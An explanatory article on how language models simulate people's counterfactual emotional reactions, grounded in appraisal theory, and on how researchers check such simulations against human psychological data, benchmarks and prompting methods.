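# LLM-Simulated Counterfactual Reactions and How Well They Match Human Psychological Data

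## What is a simulated counterfactual reaction?

A simulated counterfactual reaction is what a language model produces when it plays a person and states how that person would have reacted if something, such as an event, a message or a chatbot's reply, had been different. Psychologists and software developers collect these reactions because they cost little and because many of them concern situations the person never faced, so the real reaction can't be obtained by asking.

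Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her colleagues have accused her of not doing her share of the work. The chatbot sympathetically replies that the remark sounds unfair and that she is plainly doing her best (reply A). Anna thanks the chatbot and closes the window, a little calmer but still angry. The chatbot could instead have asked what work the colleagues had in mind and offered to help her plan a talk with them (reply B). We can't determine how Anna would have reacted to reply B by showing it to her the next morning, because by then she has read reply A and had a night's sleep.

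A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots run on such models, but a model can also write the human side of a conversation. A researcher writes a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should play (say, a 34-year-old accountant who is conscientious and takes criticism hard). The researcher adds the accusation and the chatbot's reply, then asks for Anna's next message or for a rating of her anger. The model responds as a simulated person. A simulated person who answers a survey or takes part in an experiment, as the simulated Anna does when she rates her anger, is called a synthetic participant. One who converses with a chatbot or uses other software, as she does when she answers the chatbot, is called a simulated user.

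Statisticians have a notation for reactions that never took place. Let Y be Anna's anger on a scale from 0 to 10. Y(0) is her anger after reply A, and Y(1) is her anger after reply B. She received reply A, so Y(0) is something she can report, while Y(1) is counterfactual. If Y(0) is 6 and Y(1) would have been 4, then the effect on Anna of giving reply B instead of reply A is

Y(1) − Y(0) = 4 − 6 = −2.

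Nobody observes both numbers for the same person on the same occasion. Experimenters instead estimate the average effect across people by randomly assigning reply A to some and reply B to others, then taking the difference between the two group means. That average can be −2 even if reply B would have made many people angrier, and Anna may be one of them.

The researcher can use a model to simulate both reactions, Ŷ(0) and Ŷ(1), by running it twice with the same persona prompt and conversation and changing only the chatbot's reply. The researcher can then compare Ŷ(0) with the reaction Anna reported. Anna gave no report for reply B, so the researcher can compare Ŷ(1) only with reports from other people who received that reply.

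### Changing the event, the person or the appraisal

The accusation against Anna resembles a story in the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which the psychologists Perrez and Reicherts wrote to measure how people deal with everyday stress. A colleague says that you don't do your share when the work is difficult, and later another hints that you have no real interest in it. In the good ending, you convince them that you are just more cautious than others. In bad endings to stories of this kind, the stress continues. Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave the questionnaire to three OpenAI models in *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*. Swapping the good ending for the bad one changes the event itself, while swapping reply A for reply B changes only a message about the event.

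A researcher can also keep the story and change the person. Yongsatianchot and colleagues told the models to answer as someone with depression, since Perrez and Reicherts expected depressed people to see stressful situations as less controllable and to blame themselves more. This is usually a comparison between two people. It becomes a counterfactual about Anna only if the researcher asks how she would have reacted had she been depressed. The researcher then has to decide how much else about her would have been different.

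The third possibility is to keep the event and the person the same and change the appraisal, meaning Anna's evaluation of what the accusation means for her goals and well-being. She may see the accusation as spiteful or as deserved. The researcher can write one of these appraisals into the prompt, or have the model generate an appraisal before it states a reaction. Messages often act through appraisals as well. Reply A doesn't change the fact that Anna was accused, but calling the accusation unfair may make her more likely to blame her colleagues.

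### Appraisal theory

The best-known account of how such readings lead to emotions comes from the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who set it out with Susan Folkman in the 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal and Coping*. *An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories* (Finkel, Fougea and Le Roux, 2025) goes through the book page by page to build a formal model of its theory, and provides a convenient summary of the book's definitions. Until the 1960s, psychologists defined stress either as the pressure on a person or as the body's response to it. Neither definition explains why people respond so differently to the same pressure. Lazarus and Folkman therefore defined stress as a relationship between a person and the environment that is "appraised by the person as taxing or exceeding ..." and as a danger to well-being.

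In primary appraisal, a person judges whether something is beneficial, irrelevant or stressful. This judgment depends on what is important to the person, which Lazarus and Folkman called commitments. An accusation of laziness hurts Anna because she cares about being a good colleague, but it might hardly bother someone who plans to resign on Friday. In secondary appraisal, the person weighs the available ways of coping. Lazarus and Folkman insisted that the two cannot be separated, although their names suggest a fixed order.

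Coping is whatever a person does or thinks to manage the stressful demand. In problem-focused coping, the person tries to change the situation, as when Anna asks her colleagues which tasks they meant. In emotion-focused coping, the person tries to manage the feeling, as when Anna tells herself that one remark is not worth a sleepless night. Reply B invites problem-focused coping, while reply A is closer to emotion-focused coping. Either kind changes the situation or its meaning. Anna then appraises it again, and the process repeats.

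In the formal model of Finkel and colleagues, a person finds a situation stressful, considers one strategy and rejects it, approves another and acts on it, and then finds the changed situation free of stress. As far as they could tell, the book does not explain how people get from judging a strategy to adopting it, so they added the simplest possible rule, that a person adopts whatever strategy he or she has judged good. A persona prompt based on the theory leaves the same step unspecified, and the language model will fill it in with whatever it has learned from text.

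In *Emotion and Adaptation* (1990), Smith and Lazarus made the theory specific enough to predict particular emotions. They split primary appraisal into motivational relevance (is anything I care about at stake?) and motivational congruence (is this what I want?). They split secondary appraisal into four judgements: who deserves the credit or blame, whether one can act on the situation, whether one can adjust to it emotionally, and whether it is likely to improve. They argued that psychobiological laws link these appraisals to emotions, so anyone who knows how a person evaluates a situation can predict the emotion.

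They also distinguished appraisal from knowledge. Two people can agree on all the facts and still feel different emotions because they differ over what the facts mean for them. Blame is the clearest case. Anna may know that her manager caused her trouble by reading out a complaint, but feel no anger at the manager because the manager had no choice.

Anger, guilt and sadness all start from the same primary appraisal, in which the accusation matters to Anna and is unwelcome. The rest depends on secondary appraisal:

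- Anna feels anger if she blames her colleagues. They spoke carelessly or out of malice, and could have held their tongues.
- Guilt follows if she blames herself, because she did leave the hard tasks to the others.
- What produces sadness is the sense of a loss beyond repair. She concludes that the good feeling in the team has gone, that nothing she does will bring it back, and that time will not help either.

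Smith and Lazarus also gave each emotion a function and a characteristic urge. Anger moves a person to remove the source of harm, guilt to make amends, and sadness to seek help or to let go of what is lost. Anna would therefore probably type different things to the chatbot depending on whether she felt angry, guilty or sad, even though the event is the same.

### Emotions as positions on several scales

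Other appraisal theorists describe the same territory with continuous scales, and most of the rating questions that researchers now put to language models look like theirs. In 1985 Smith and Ellsworth had people recall past experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience on a set of proposed scales. Six independent appraisal dimensions came out of the ratings:

- pleasantness
- the effort the person expected to need
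- certainty about what was going on
- attentional activity, or how far the person wanted to attend to the situation or shut it out
- responsibility and control, running from oneself to somebody else
- situational control, meaning control by circumstances as opposed to any human being

Each emotion then has a typical position on the six scales. Ellsworth and Smith (1988) later noted of these results, in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, that pleasantness best separated the 15 emotions overall but did little to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. Unpleasant emotions differed mainly in who or what had caused the situation.

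In the 1988 study, Ellsworth and Smith gave 240 students an appraisal rather than an emotion. The students recalled an unpleasant experience that fitted it, such as one in which somebody else was responsible, and rated what they had felt on scales from 1 to 9. Anger averaged 5.80 when another person had been responsible or in control and 4.51 when the students themselves had been. Guilt averaged 2.97 in the first case and 5.00 in the second. Sadness averaged 6.91 when circumstances beyond anyone's control had determined events and 5.50 when people had, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for the other appraisals, chiefly how unpleasant and important the event was and how many obstacles it involved. Emotions also did not differ as the theory predicted between experiences chosen for being certain or uncertain, or between those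 chosen for holding or repelling the students' attention.

People who held themselves responsible still reported a fair amount of anger, and most students described a blend of two or more emotions. A change of appraisal shifts the mix of emotions. If changing one sentence of the prompt switched a simulated Anna from pure anger to pure guilt, her reaction would resemble a textbook description more than it resembled these students' reactions.

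Average ratings from a later study, *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, show a similar pattern, with higher numbers for stronger appraisals:

| Appraisal | Anger | Guilt | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else was responsible | 5.82 | 1.73 | 3.55 |
| I was responsible | 2.02 | 5.79 | 2.53 |
| I could act on the problem | 2.45 | 4.68 | 2.22 |
| It was important | 4.66 | 4.49 | 5.80 |

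Responsibility separates anger from guilt about as clearly as any measure in this kind of research. Sadness is harder to distinguish. The theory ties it to a feeling that nothing can be done, but angry people felt about as unable to act on the problem (the difference between 2.45 and 2.22 was not statistically significant). Most standard deviations are around 2, so ratings of single episodes overlap a great deal across emotions.

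Most of this evidence comes from people describing their appraisals and emotions from memory. It shows that the two go together in people's accounts, but it is much weaker evidence that the appraisal caused the emotion, since someone who remembers being furious may well conclude afterward that somebody else was at fault. A language model has learned from accounts like these, so it could reproduce the link between blame and anger whether or not blame causes anger.

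Constructionists, most prominently Lisa Feldman Barrett, reject the idea that each emotion has a fixed appraisal pattern. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida argue that "anger" is a category of varied instances, which the brain constructs to suit each situation. They count appraisals among the features of an instance, describing how the person experiences the situation. If they are right, a simulation also has to reproduce how anger varies from person to person, and one that matched only the average pattern would miss this variation.

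### What simulated reactions are for

The simplest use is in pilot studies. A psychologist who wants to know which chatbot replies calm people down can try forty wordings on synthetic participants, then pay human participants to read only the most promising few. The human study will usually show whether the simulation was wrong about those few, but it won't identify good wordings that the psychologist had already discarded.

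Chatbot developers also use simulated users to test their products before release. They can repeat the same conversation many times and change a single reply, which is impossible with a person who remembers the last attempt. They can also test what happens when a chatbot answers a distressed user coldly, without distressing a real person. This testing often ends with the simulation, because no human study has to follow.

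Training puts the most weight on simulated reactions, since the model under training changes its behaviour to suit them. In October 2026 Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, published a method that relies on counterfactual reactions in the strict sense. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others know, want and intend.) Their assistant, built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, helps with mathematics, programming and writing. At each turn it can ask a question, submit its last answer as final, or start a new draft. When it drafts, it goes through a hidden loop:

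1. It writes a draft.
2. It predicts what the user would say in reply.
3. A fixed set of rules sorts the predicted reply into satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the user seems likely to be unsatisfied, the assistant revises and predicts again, up to three times. Then it shows the latest draft.

The assistant learns to predict replies by comparing its predictions with real ones, but a user replies only to the draft they are shown. After the conversation, Zeng and colleagues therefore ask the simulated user, a larger model called Qwen3-32B, how it would have replied to each discarded draft. If the simulated user were playing Anna, the assistant might draft reply A, predict that she would find it hollow, and show her reply B instead. Her counterfactual reaction would be the answer the simulated Anna gives afterwards, when asked how she would have replied to A.

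In symbols, the counterfactual reply to draft number k is a sample

ũ(k) ~ U( · | h, d(0), û(0), …, d(k−1), û(k−1), d(k), z),

where U is the simulated user, h the conversation so far, d a draft, û the assistant's prediction of the reply to it, and z what the user knows and the assistant does not, such as the requirements of the task. Training then raises the probability that the assistant gives to the words of ũ(k) when it makes its prediction. A second training signal rewards success at the task and deducts a little for the user's time and effort.

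Under this formula, the simulated user sees only the conversation and the first draft, number 0, when reacting to that draft, just as a real user would have if the assistant had shown it. For a later discarded draft, the simulated user also sees the earlier drafts and the assistant's guesses about its own replies, which a real user would not have seen. The simulated reaction to a later draft therefore comes from a slightly different situation than the counterfactual in which the assistant simply showed that draft.

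The method improved the assistant, which solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the prediction training, scores fell on all three kinds of task. The drops on mathematics and programming were little larger than the scores' standard errors, but every comparison they ran showed a drop. The prediction training improved predictions of the user's replies much more clearly. On a 0-to-100 measure of shared words, predicted and actual replies on programming tasks scored 43.8 with the training and 12.8 without it. This comparison removes replies to both shown and discarded drafts, so it does not isolate the gain from the counterfactual replies.

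The simulated user wrote all the replies in these experiments, both those the assistant learned from and those used to test its predictions. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the assistant can predict real users' replies, and they call a study with human users the most important next step.

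## What would count as a match with human data?

Because nobody can observe Anna's counterfactual reaction, researchers have to check the simulated one against other human data. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a researcher gives two copies of a persona prompt different replies, the difference between the copies' reactions describes a profile rather than a particular person. If the prompt describes a conscientious 34-year-old accountant, the comparable human figure is the average effect among conscientious 34-year-old accountants.

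A randomised experiment can supply such an average if enough accountants take part. Usually too few do, so researchers compare averages over the whole sample or over broad groups.

Researchers can also measure one person several times, for instance by having Anna rate the two replies a week apart. This shows how much her ratings differ from other people's and from each other. It works well for short stories about other people's troubles but less well for her own distress, because she would read the second reply with the first in mind.

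Chatbot logs record real reactions without an experiment. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for ChatGPT replies that clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had claimed. Among users who wrote back, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Simulated users given the same conversations should show a similar difference. But ChatGPT did not challenge users at random, and the challenged conversations differed from the endorsed ones in topic, length and date. Some of the 12-point difference may therefore come from differences in the users and their conversations rather than from the challenge itself. The percentages also exclude users who left without replying.

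A log is even less useful once the chatbot behaves differently than it did in the recording. If Anna thanked the chatbot for reply A, but reply B asks a question, a simulated Anna can reasonably answer it instead. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether a simulated user keeps the real user's goal, requirements and manner while responding to the new conversation. To test their measures, Zhou and colleagues damaged simulated users in ten ways, such as giving them a different goal or telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether the scores dropped. Four earlier sets of measures detected at most six of the ten faults, and some combined scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work. The new measures detected all ten, though Zhou and colleagues chose both the faults and the measures.

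### Five kinds of match

"The simulation matches the human data" can mean at least five different things.

| Kind of match | What the researcher compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How strong the reaction is in one condition | Mean error: simulated average minus human average |
| Distribution | How ratings spread over the scale | Wasserstein distance |
| Structure | How answers go together, such as blame with anger | Gap between simulated and human correlations |
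| Effect | How much the reaction changes between conditions | Error in the effect; over many experiments, the correlation and relative size of effects |
| Individual prediction | Which person gives which answer | Accuracy divided by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers |

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the simulated ratings would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ones. Suppose ten people rate their distress after reply A, five at 2 and five at 10, and the simulator gives ten ratings of 6. Both averages are 6, so the mean error is zero. But to match the human ratings, five of the simulated ratings would have to move down 4 points and five would have to move up 4 points, so the Wasserstein distance is 4 points.

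A simulated sample can fail to match the structure of human data by showing too strong a relationship between variables. People who blame others are angrier on average, but many of them are not very angry. If blame and anger always rose together in the simulated sample, Kutzner and colleagues would count that as a failure.

Comparing simulated and human effects takes two numbers, their correlation and the ratio of their sizes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used participants' interviews and survey answers to simulate their responses in five published experiments. Simulated and human effects correlated at 0.92, so experiments with larger human effects generally had larger simulated ones, but the simulated effects were a median of 4.9 times too large. A psychologist could use such results to rank chatbot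 replies, but she would recruit far too few people if she used the simulated effect size to plan her study.

The usual measure of individual prediction can also be misleading, because it gives credit for guessing common answers. Park and colleagues' simulations picked the participant's own answer to 72.8% of survey questions, and the participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.92. Giving everybody the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, for a ratio of 0.75. Measured from that baseline, the simulations covered about two thirds of the distance to the participants' own consistency.

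### Right average, wrong effect

Level and effect are the two that people most often confuse. Suppose people rate their distress at 6 after reply A and at 4 after reply B, and two simulators try to reproduce this:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Overall mean | Effect of B instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Simulator 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | −2 |

Simulator 1 gets the overall mean right and is closer in each condition, off by 1 point where simulator 2 is off by 2, but it misses the effect completely. A developer who had to choose between the replies should still use simulator 2, because it gets the effect exactly right even though it overstates everyone's distress.

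The algebra is short. Let e(0) be the simulator's error after reply A and e(1) its error after reply B. Then

error in the effect = e(1) − e(0).

An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out when one condition is subtracted from the other. Simulator 2 is 2 points too high after both replies, so the error in its estimated difference is 2 − 2 = 0. Simulator 1 is 1 point too low after reply A and 1 point too high after reply B, so the error in its estimated difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 points.

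With real data too, a model that simulates people's answers more accurately may not estimate treatment effects more accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants in a 62-country climate experiment. They measured how far each simulated answer was from the person's real answer and how far each simulated effect was from the human effect. Across countries, models and prompts, the two errors correlated at only 0.10.

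Li and Ji also chose a prompt by how well it reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a careful developer would. The chosen prompt, which contained the answers of six similar people, increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A different prompt, which made the model reason from values to beliefs to personal norms before it answered, lowered that error in eight of the nine but did not reliably bring individual answers closer to the human ones. The models are old and cheap, and the subject was always climate change, so the size of the problem may differ elsewhere. But errors cancel as a matter of arithmetic, whichever model is used.

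### The noise ceiling

Human data contain noise, so no simulator should be expected to reach a correlation of 1 with them. Another sample of people would have given slightly different averages, and the same people would have given slightly different answers on another day. The noise ceiling is the best agreement one can expect given this noise.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, estimated how closely two groups of human respondents would agree in a survey of Baltimore residents. They registered simulated answers to 22 new questions before any human had answered them. They later split the human respondents at random into two halves, many times over, and compared the halves. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the halves agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. The simulation agreed with the human ranking at 0.71, so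 nearly all of its shortfall came from its own error rather than noise in the human data. When they ranked the questions by how differently conservatives and liberals answered, the halves agreed at only 0.35. Most of the questions were about things like open windows and local shops, on which conservatives and liberals hardly differ. The simulation reached 0.08 on this ranking.

The simulation probably had a good deal of room to score above 0.08, even though the two halves of the human sample agreed at only 0.35. Both halves are noisy, and each contains only half the people, so their agreement understates how well a simulation could do. If r is the agreement between the halves, the standard formulas for measurement error give 2r/(1 + r) for the agreement between two full samples, and the square root of that for the best possible correlation between a noise-free prediction and one full sample.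 For r = 0.35, that best possible correlation is about 0.72, though the estimate is shaky because r ranged from 0.05 to 0.60 across most of the splits. On differences between employed and unemployed residents, the simulation scored 0.57 while the halves agreed at 0.55, which could not happen if agreement between halves were a true upper limit.

When several people rate the same item, a simulator's ratings can be compared with two ceilings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses both. The first is the agreement between a single rater and the average of the others, and a simulator that reaches it does as well as a typical person. The second depends on the reliability of the average rating, and it is higher because averaging cancels out individual quirks. A simulator can therefore beat the typical human rater and still be well below the second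 ceiling.

We can't calculate a ceiling for Anna's own effect, the difference between her reactions to reply A and reply B, because that would require measuring each reaction more than once.

### Why averages can match when individuals don't

Individual quirks cancel out in averages, which also explains how a simulator can predict averages very well but individuals badly. For example, people's anger might average 2 for a late train, 5 for a forgotten birthday and 8 for an accusation of laziness. Anna is always a point above average (3, 6 and 9), and her colleague Ben is always a point below (1, 4 and 7). A simulator that answers 2, 5 and 8 for both of them matches the averages perfectly, and its answers correlate perfectly with each person's across the three events. But because it gives the same answers for both, it can't be used to tell which of them is angrier.

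It matters whether a study reports correlations across questions or across people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their "digital twins", simulated people each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. On 164 new outcomes, the correlation across people averaged about 0.20. The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers scored 0.629. An accuracy of 1 means that every answer was exactly right, and 0 means that every answer was off by the full length of the scale.

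Equally accurate simulations can also differ in how well they correlate with human answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are one point off for each person, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. As with simulator 2, a constant error shifts the level of the answers while preserving the differences between people.

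### Is the human yardstick itself sound?

Much of the human data comes from people who read about an event and say how they would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and people are not especially good at it. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision. They expected to be much less happy if they were denied tenure than if they received it. Professors whose tenure had already been decided reported being about as happy whether they had received it or not.

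Part of the forecasting error may come from how people interpret the questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people often take the forecasting question to be about their feelings toward the event, while the later question is about their feelings in general. When both questions were about the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings fairly well.

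A simulator that matches imagined reactions reproduces people's forecasts of how they would feel, including their errors. If participants who imagine being accused of laziness overestimate how long they would stay angry, a faithful simulation of them will overestimate it too. A simulator that predicted the real course of the anger would score worse on the same data. Imagined reactions are the right target for a psychologist who wants to pilot a study with written stories, but a developer who wants to know how upset users will be tomorrow morning needs reports from people who have lived through something similar.

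What people say also differs from what they do. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that people say they would pay more for things than they actually pay, and that their reports of environmentally friendly behaviour agree only moderately with the behaviour itself. They conclude that simulations meant to forecast behaviour should be tested on behaviour, if possible outside the laboratory. The only such tests they know of use laboratory tasks and economic games.

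Li and Ji's climate data show why matching stated attitudes isn't enough. Their participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted, and how firmly they believed in climate change barely correlated with how many trees they earned (r = 0.11). Among participants simulated with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt that reasoned from values to norms. So a prompt built on a psychological theory can bring the effects closer to the human ones, as this one did, while making simulated participants act on their beliefs far more consistently than the human participants did.

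Kutzner and colleagues accept self-reports for questions about experience or opinion. Anger is an experience, and Anna is the best source on how angry she is. The chatbot's log is a better source than her own prediction for behaviour, such as whether she closes the window, sends an insult or comes back the next day.

### The Artificial Societies Benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest set of checks so far. Its eleven tests compare nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with human data from twenty sources such as national surveys, personality questionnaires and experiments. The London company Artificial Societies ran and paid for the work, and several of the people involved also worked on Kutzner and colleagues' framework.

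Four of the tests cover how answers change when the researcher repeats or rewords a question, which the five kinds of match leave out. People are inconsistent in characteristic ways, so a simulated person whose answers never changed would be less humanlike. Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which general life satisfaction correlated with satisfaction in one area of life at about 0.32 when the general question came first, and at 0.67 when it came second.

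The benchmark sets no pass mark, so no model passes or fails. The table gives one main result for each test.

| Test | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Gave the same answer about 73% of the time | 54% to 99%; seven models above the human figure |
| Linked questions | Contradicted themselves on about 8% of opposed personality items | 0.5% to 24% |
| Paraphrased questions | Kept their answer about 85% of the time | 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
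| Changed survey format | Chose one answer 4.4 points less often when the options ran in reverse | From 10.6 points less often to 0.5 more often in the four models reported |
| Relations within a questionnaire | Used the whole of a scale from 0 to 10 on immigration | Every model left out some answers; one used only 6 to 10 |
| Relations with independent measures | One choice between gambles correlated at 0.28 with numerical skill | 0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
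| Separation of different traits | Items on the same topic correlated more strongly than items on different topics, by 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.07 in the four models with a usable result |
| Answer distributions | Reference answers to a personality questionnaire | 38% to 70% of answers would have to move to another option |
| Groups and individuals | The same 430 people's own answers | Richer profiles clearly helped some models, such as Gemini, and not others |
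| Experimental effects | Changing who made an argument moved its rating by 0.52 points on average | Mean error of 0.23 to 1.10 points |
| Underlying trait structure | Reference pattern of how items relate to traits | Moderate errors in five models; no usable result for four |

Four of the nine models predicted experimental effects less accurately than a simulator that gave an argument the same rating whoever made it. Such a simulator would have predicted an effect of zero every time, with a mean error of 0.52. Grok 4.3 did best, with a mean error of 0.23.

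No model was best on every measure. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the human answer distributions on the personality questionnaire, but its answers also contradicted each other the most. For comparison, Chidichimo and colleagues included a program that uses no language model and draws each answer at random from the human answers to that question. It reproduced the distributions far better than any model did, with about 5% of answers out of place. Because it drew each answer separately, it lost most of the connections between answers, and its correlations between traits were off by 0.17 on average. A second program that kept track of those connections was off by 0.04. Matching the human distribution on each question is therefore weak evidence that the connections between answers match too.

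The tests also have limits. The human data are public, so the models' training data may include some of them. Most models ran with reasoning switched off. None of the experiments measured an emotional reaction to an event, which a simulation of Anna would have to get right.

The experiments also compared different groups of people with different groups of simulated people. Chidichimo and colleagues state that this doesn't validate copying one persona into two conditions and reading the difference as a counterfactual reaction. To validate this method, a researcher would first have to run the same persona several times in the same condition to see how much its answers vary by chance. The difference between conditions would then have to match the human effect among people with a similar profile.

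## How is a model prompted to react through appraisals?

The simplest way to simulate Anna's reaction is to tell a model who she is and what happened, then ask how she feels. In more elaborate methods, the model writes how she evaluates the event before naming an emotion, a second model criticises that evaluation, or a program stores her anger and trust as numbers and updates them with every message. The most expensive methods train the model on what real people wrote.

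Researchers have tested some of these methods only on the easier task of emotion recognition, in which the model names the emotion behind something a person has already said. If Anna has typed that she can't believe they said it to her face, her words partly reveal her emotion. A simulation has to predict those words, or her anger rating, without seeing either.

### Asking directly

Plain role-play needs only the persona prompt, the situation and a question such as "How angry are you now, from 0 to 10?" The model may well use Anna's appraisals, but the researcher can't see which ones. If the simulated Anna is calmer after reply B, she may have found something she can do about the accusation, or the model may simply have learned that people calm down when someone offers help.

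To get more detail, a researcher can have the model fill in a psychological questionnaire in role, as Yongsatianchot and colleagues did with the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire. The persona and story stay the same, but the model gives a number for each of many items, on topics such as control, blame and coping. The researcher can then compare each number with the human average for that item.

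The arrangement of the items affects the answers. If the model answers all the items in one run, each answer stays in the context and influences the next, much as when a person fills in a form. Asking each item in a separate run removes that influence, but the simulated Anna may then take all the blame on one item and report no guilt on the next. If the emotion items come first, the model gives an anger rating and may then choose a blame rating to fit it, whereas in appraisal theory the judgment of blame comes before the anger.

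### Stating appraisals first

The prompt below makes the model follow the theory's order. Its questions follow the six appraisals of Smith and Lazarus, with separate questions for blaming oneself and blaming others because people often do both.

> Play Anna, a 34-year-old accountant who is conscientious and takes criticism hard. Today her colleagues accused her of not doing her share of the work, and she told a chatbot about it. **The chatbot answered that the remark sounds unfair and that she is plainly doing her best.** Answer as Anna, in this order, giving ratings as whole numbers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). (1) Appraisals: How much does this matter to me? How unwelcome is it? How far are my colleagues to blame? How far am I to blame? How much can I do about it? How well could I live with it if nothing changed? How likely is it to get better? (2) Emotions: How angry, guilty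 and sad am I? (3) Coping: In one sentence, what will I do or tell myself now? (4) Words: What exactly do I type to the chatbot? If I would not answer, write "no reply".

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The model rates blame and control before it rates Anna's anger, so those ratings can affect the anger rating, but they don't have to. The model can also draw on the accusation and the chatbot's reply directly, so it can rate the colleagues' blame at 2 and Anna's anger at 8 without breaking any rule in the prompt.

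To generate the counterfactual reaction to reply B, the researcher replaces only the sentence in bold with "The chatbot asked what work her colleagues had in mind and offered to help her plan a talk with them." To change only the appraisal of control, the researcher goes back to reply A, deletes the question "How much can I do about it?" and adds to Anna's description that she thinks she can do quite a lot about the accusation (7 out of 10). The numbers in this table are invented examples of what the model might return.

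| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply A, control set to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues are to blame | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| I can do something about it | 3 | 7 | 7 (set by the researcher) |
| It is likely to get better | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Anger | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Guilt | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Write Ŷ for the simulated anger. Then

effect of reply B: Ŷ(B) − Ŷ(A) = 4 − 6 = −2

effect of control: Ŷ(A, control 7) − Ŷ(A, control 3) = 5 − 6 = −1.

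In this made-up case, a greater sense of control would account for about half of reply B's calming effect. The rest would come from other changes, such as blaming the colleagues less. The −1 also partly reflects other appraisals, because the model rated them again and Anna became more hopeful. To isolate the effect of control, a researcher has to fix those ratings too. Because the same prompt gives somewhat different numbers each time, the researcher should also compare averages over many runs.

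The calculation describes how control and anger are related in the model's text, which may differ from how they are related in Anna. The human ratings give some reason for caution. In people's memories of negative episodes, the ability to act on the problem was associated with guilt far more than with anger or sadness. A simulated Anna who gains control and simply feels better in every way would not fit that pattern. Reply B may also lead the model to imagine a different Anna, such as a more confident one (user drift), in which case the −2 is a difference between two people.

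Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, built a similar chain into a chatbot. Before answering, the chatbot writes down the facts, the user's needs, the user's appraisals, the resulting emotion and a strategy for its reply. Zhang and colleagues express the order as a product of probabilities, given the conversation so far:

p(facts) · p(needs) · p(appraisals | facts, needs) · p(emotion | appraisals) · p(strategy | facts, needs, appraisals, emotion)

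The fourth factor expresses Smith and Lazarus's claim that anyone who knows the appraisals can predict the emotion. But as with the prompt for Anna, the whole conversation is in the model's context when it writes the emotion, so the formula describes an intended order of reasoning and cannot enforce it.

During training, the same model also simulates the user by predicting how the reply it has just written will change the user's needs, appraisals and emotion. A second model scores how plausible this change is, and the score becomes part of the chatbot's reward. The model can also predict several steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that looking further ahead reduces the error from ignoring later consequences, but the proof doesn't account for mistakes in the predictions. These mistakes can accumulate with each step, so in practice the model predicts only a short way ahead. Plausibility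 is a weak standard, since Anna could plausibly react to reply B with relief, irritation or silence.

### Do the extra steps help?

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, compared four prompts on one model, Claude Opus 4.8. All four asked for an estimate of a person's emotions after an event, and they differed in the reasoning they required:

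- The plain prompt required none.
- The appraisal prompt had five steps: what the situation means, what the person wanted and expected, how the event violated this, ratings of appraisals such as agency and coping potential, and a conclusion.
- The neuroscience prompt went through what catches the person's attention, which memories it brings up, and how the front of the brain evaluates and regulates the response.
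- The combined prompt joined the appraisal and neuroscience steps.

Three researchers each contributed ten events from their own lives or the lives of people close to them, then judged pairs of outputs for all 30 events without knowing which prompt had produced them. The appraisal and combined prompts, which both include appraisal steps, ranked above the other two, and the plain prompt came last most often. The top two prompts each did best on 15 events, but they differed by type of event. The appraisal prompt did best on 14 of the 17 events with a single trigger, and the combined prompt on 12 of the 13 in which several things happened at once. On simple events, the combined prompt's outputs tended to include invented links to the person's past.

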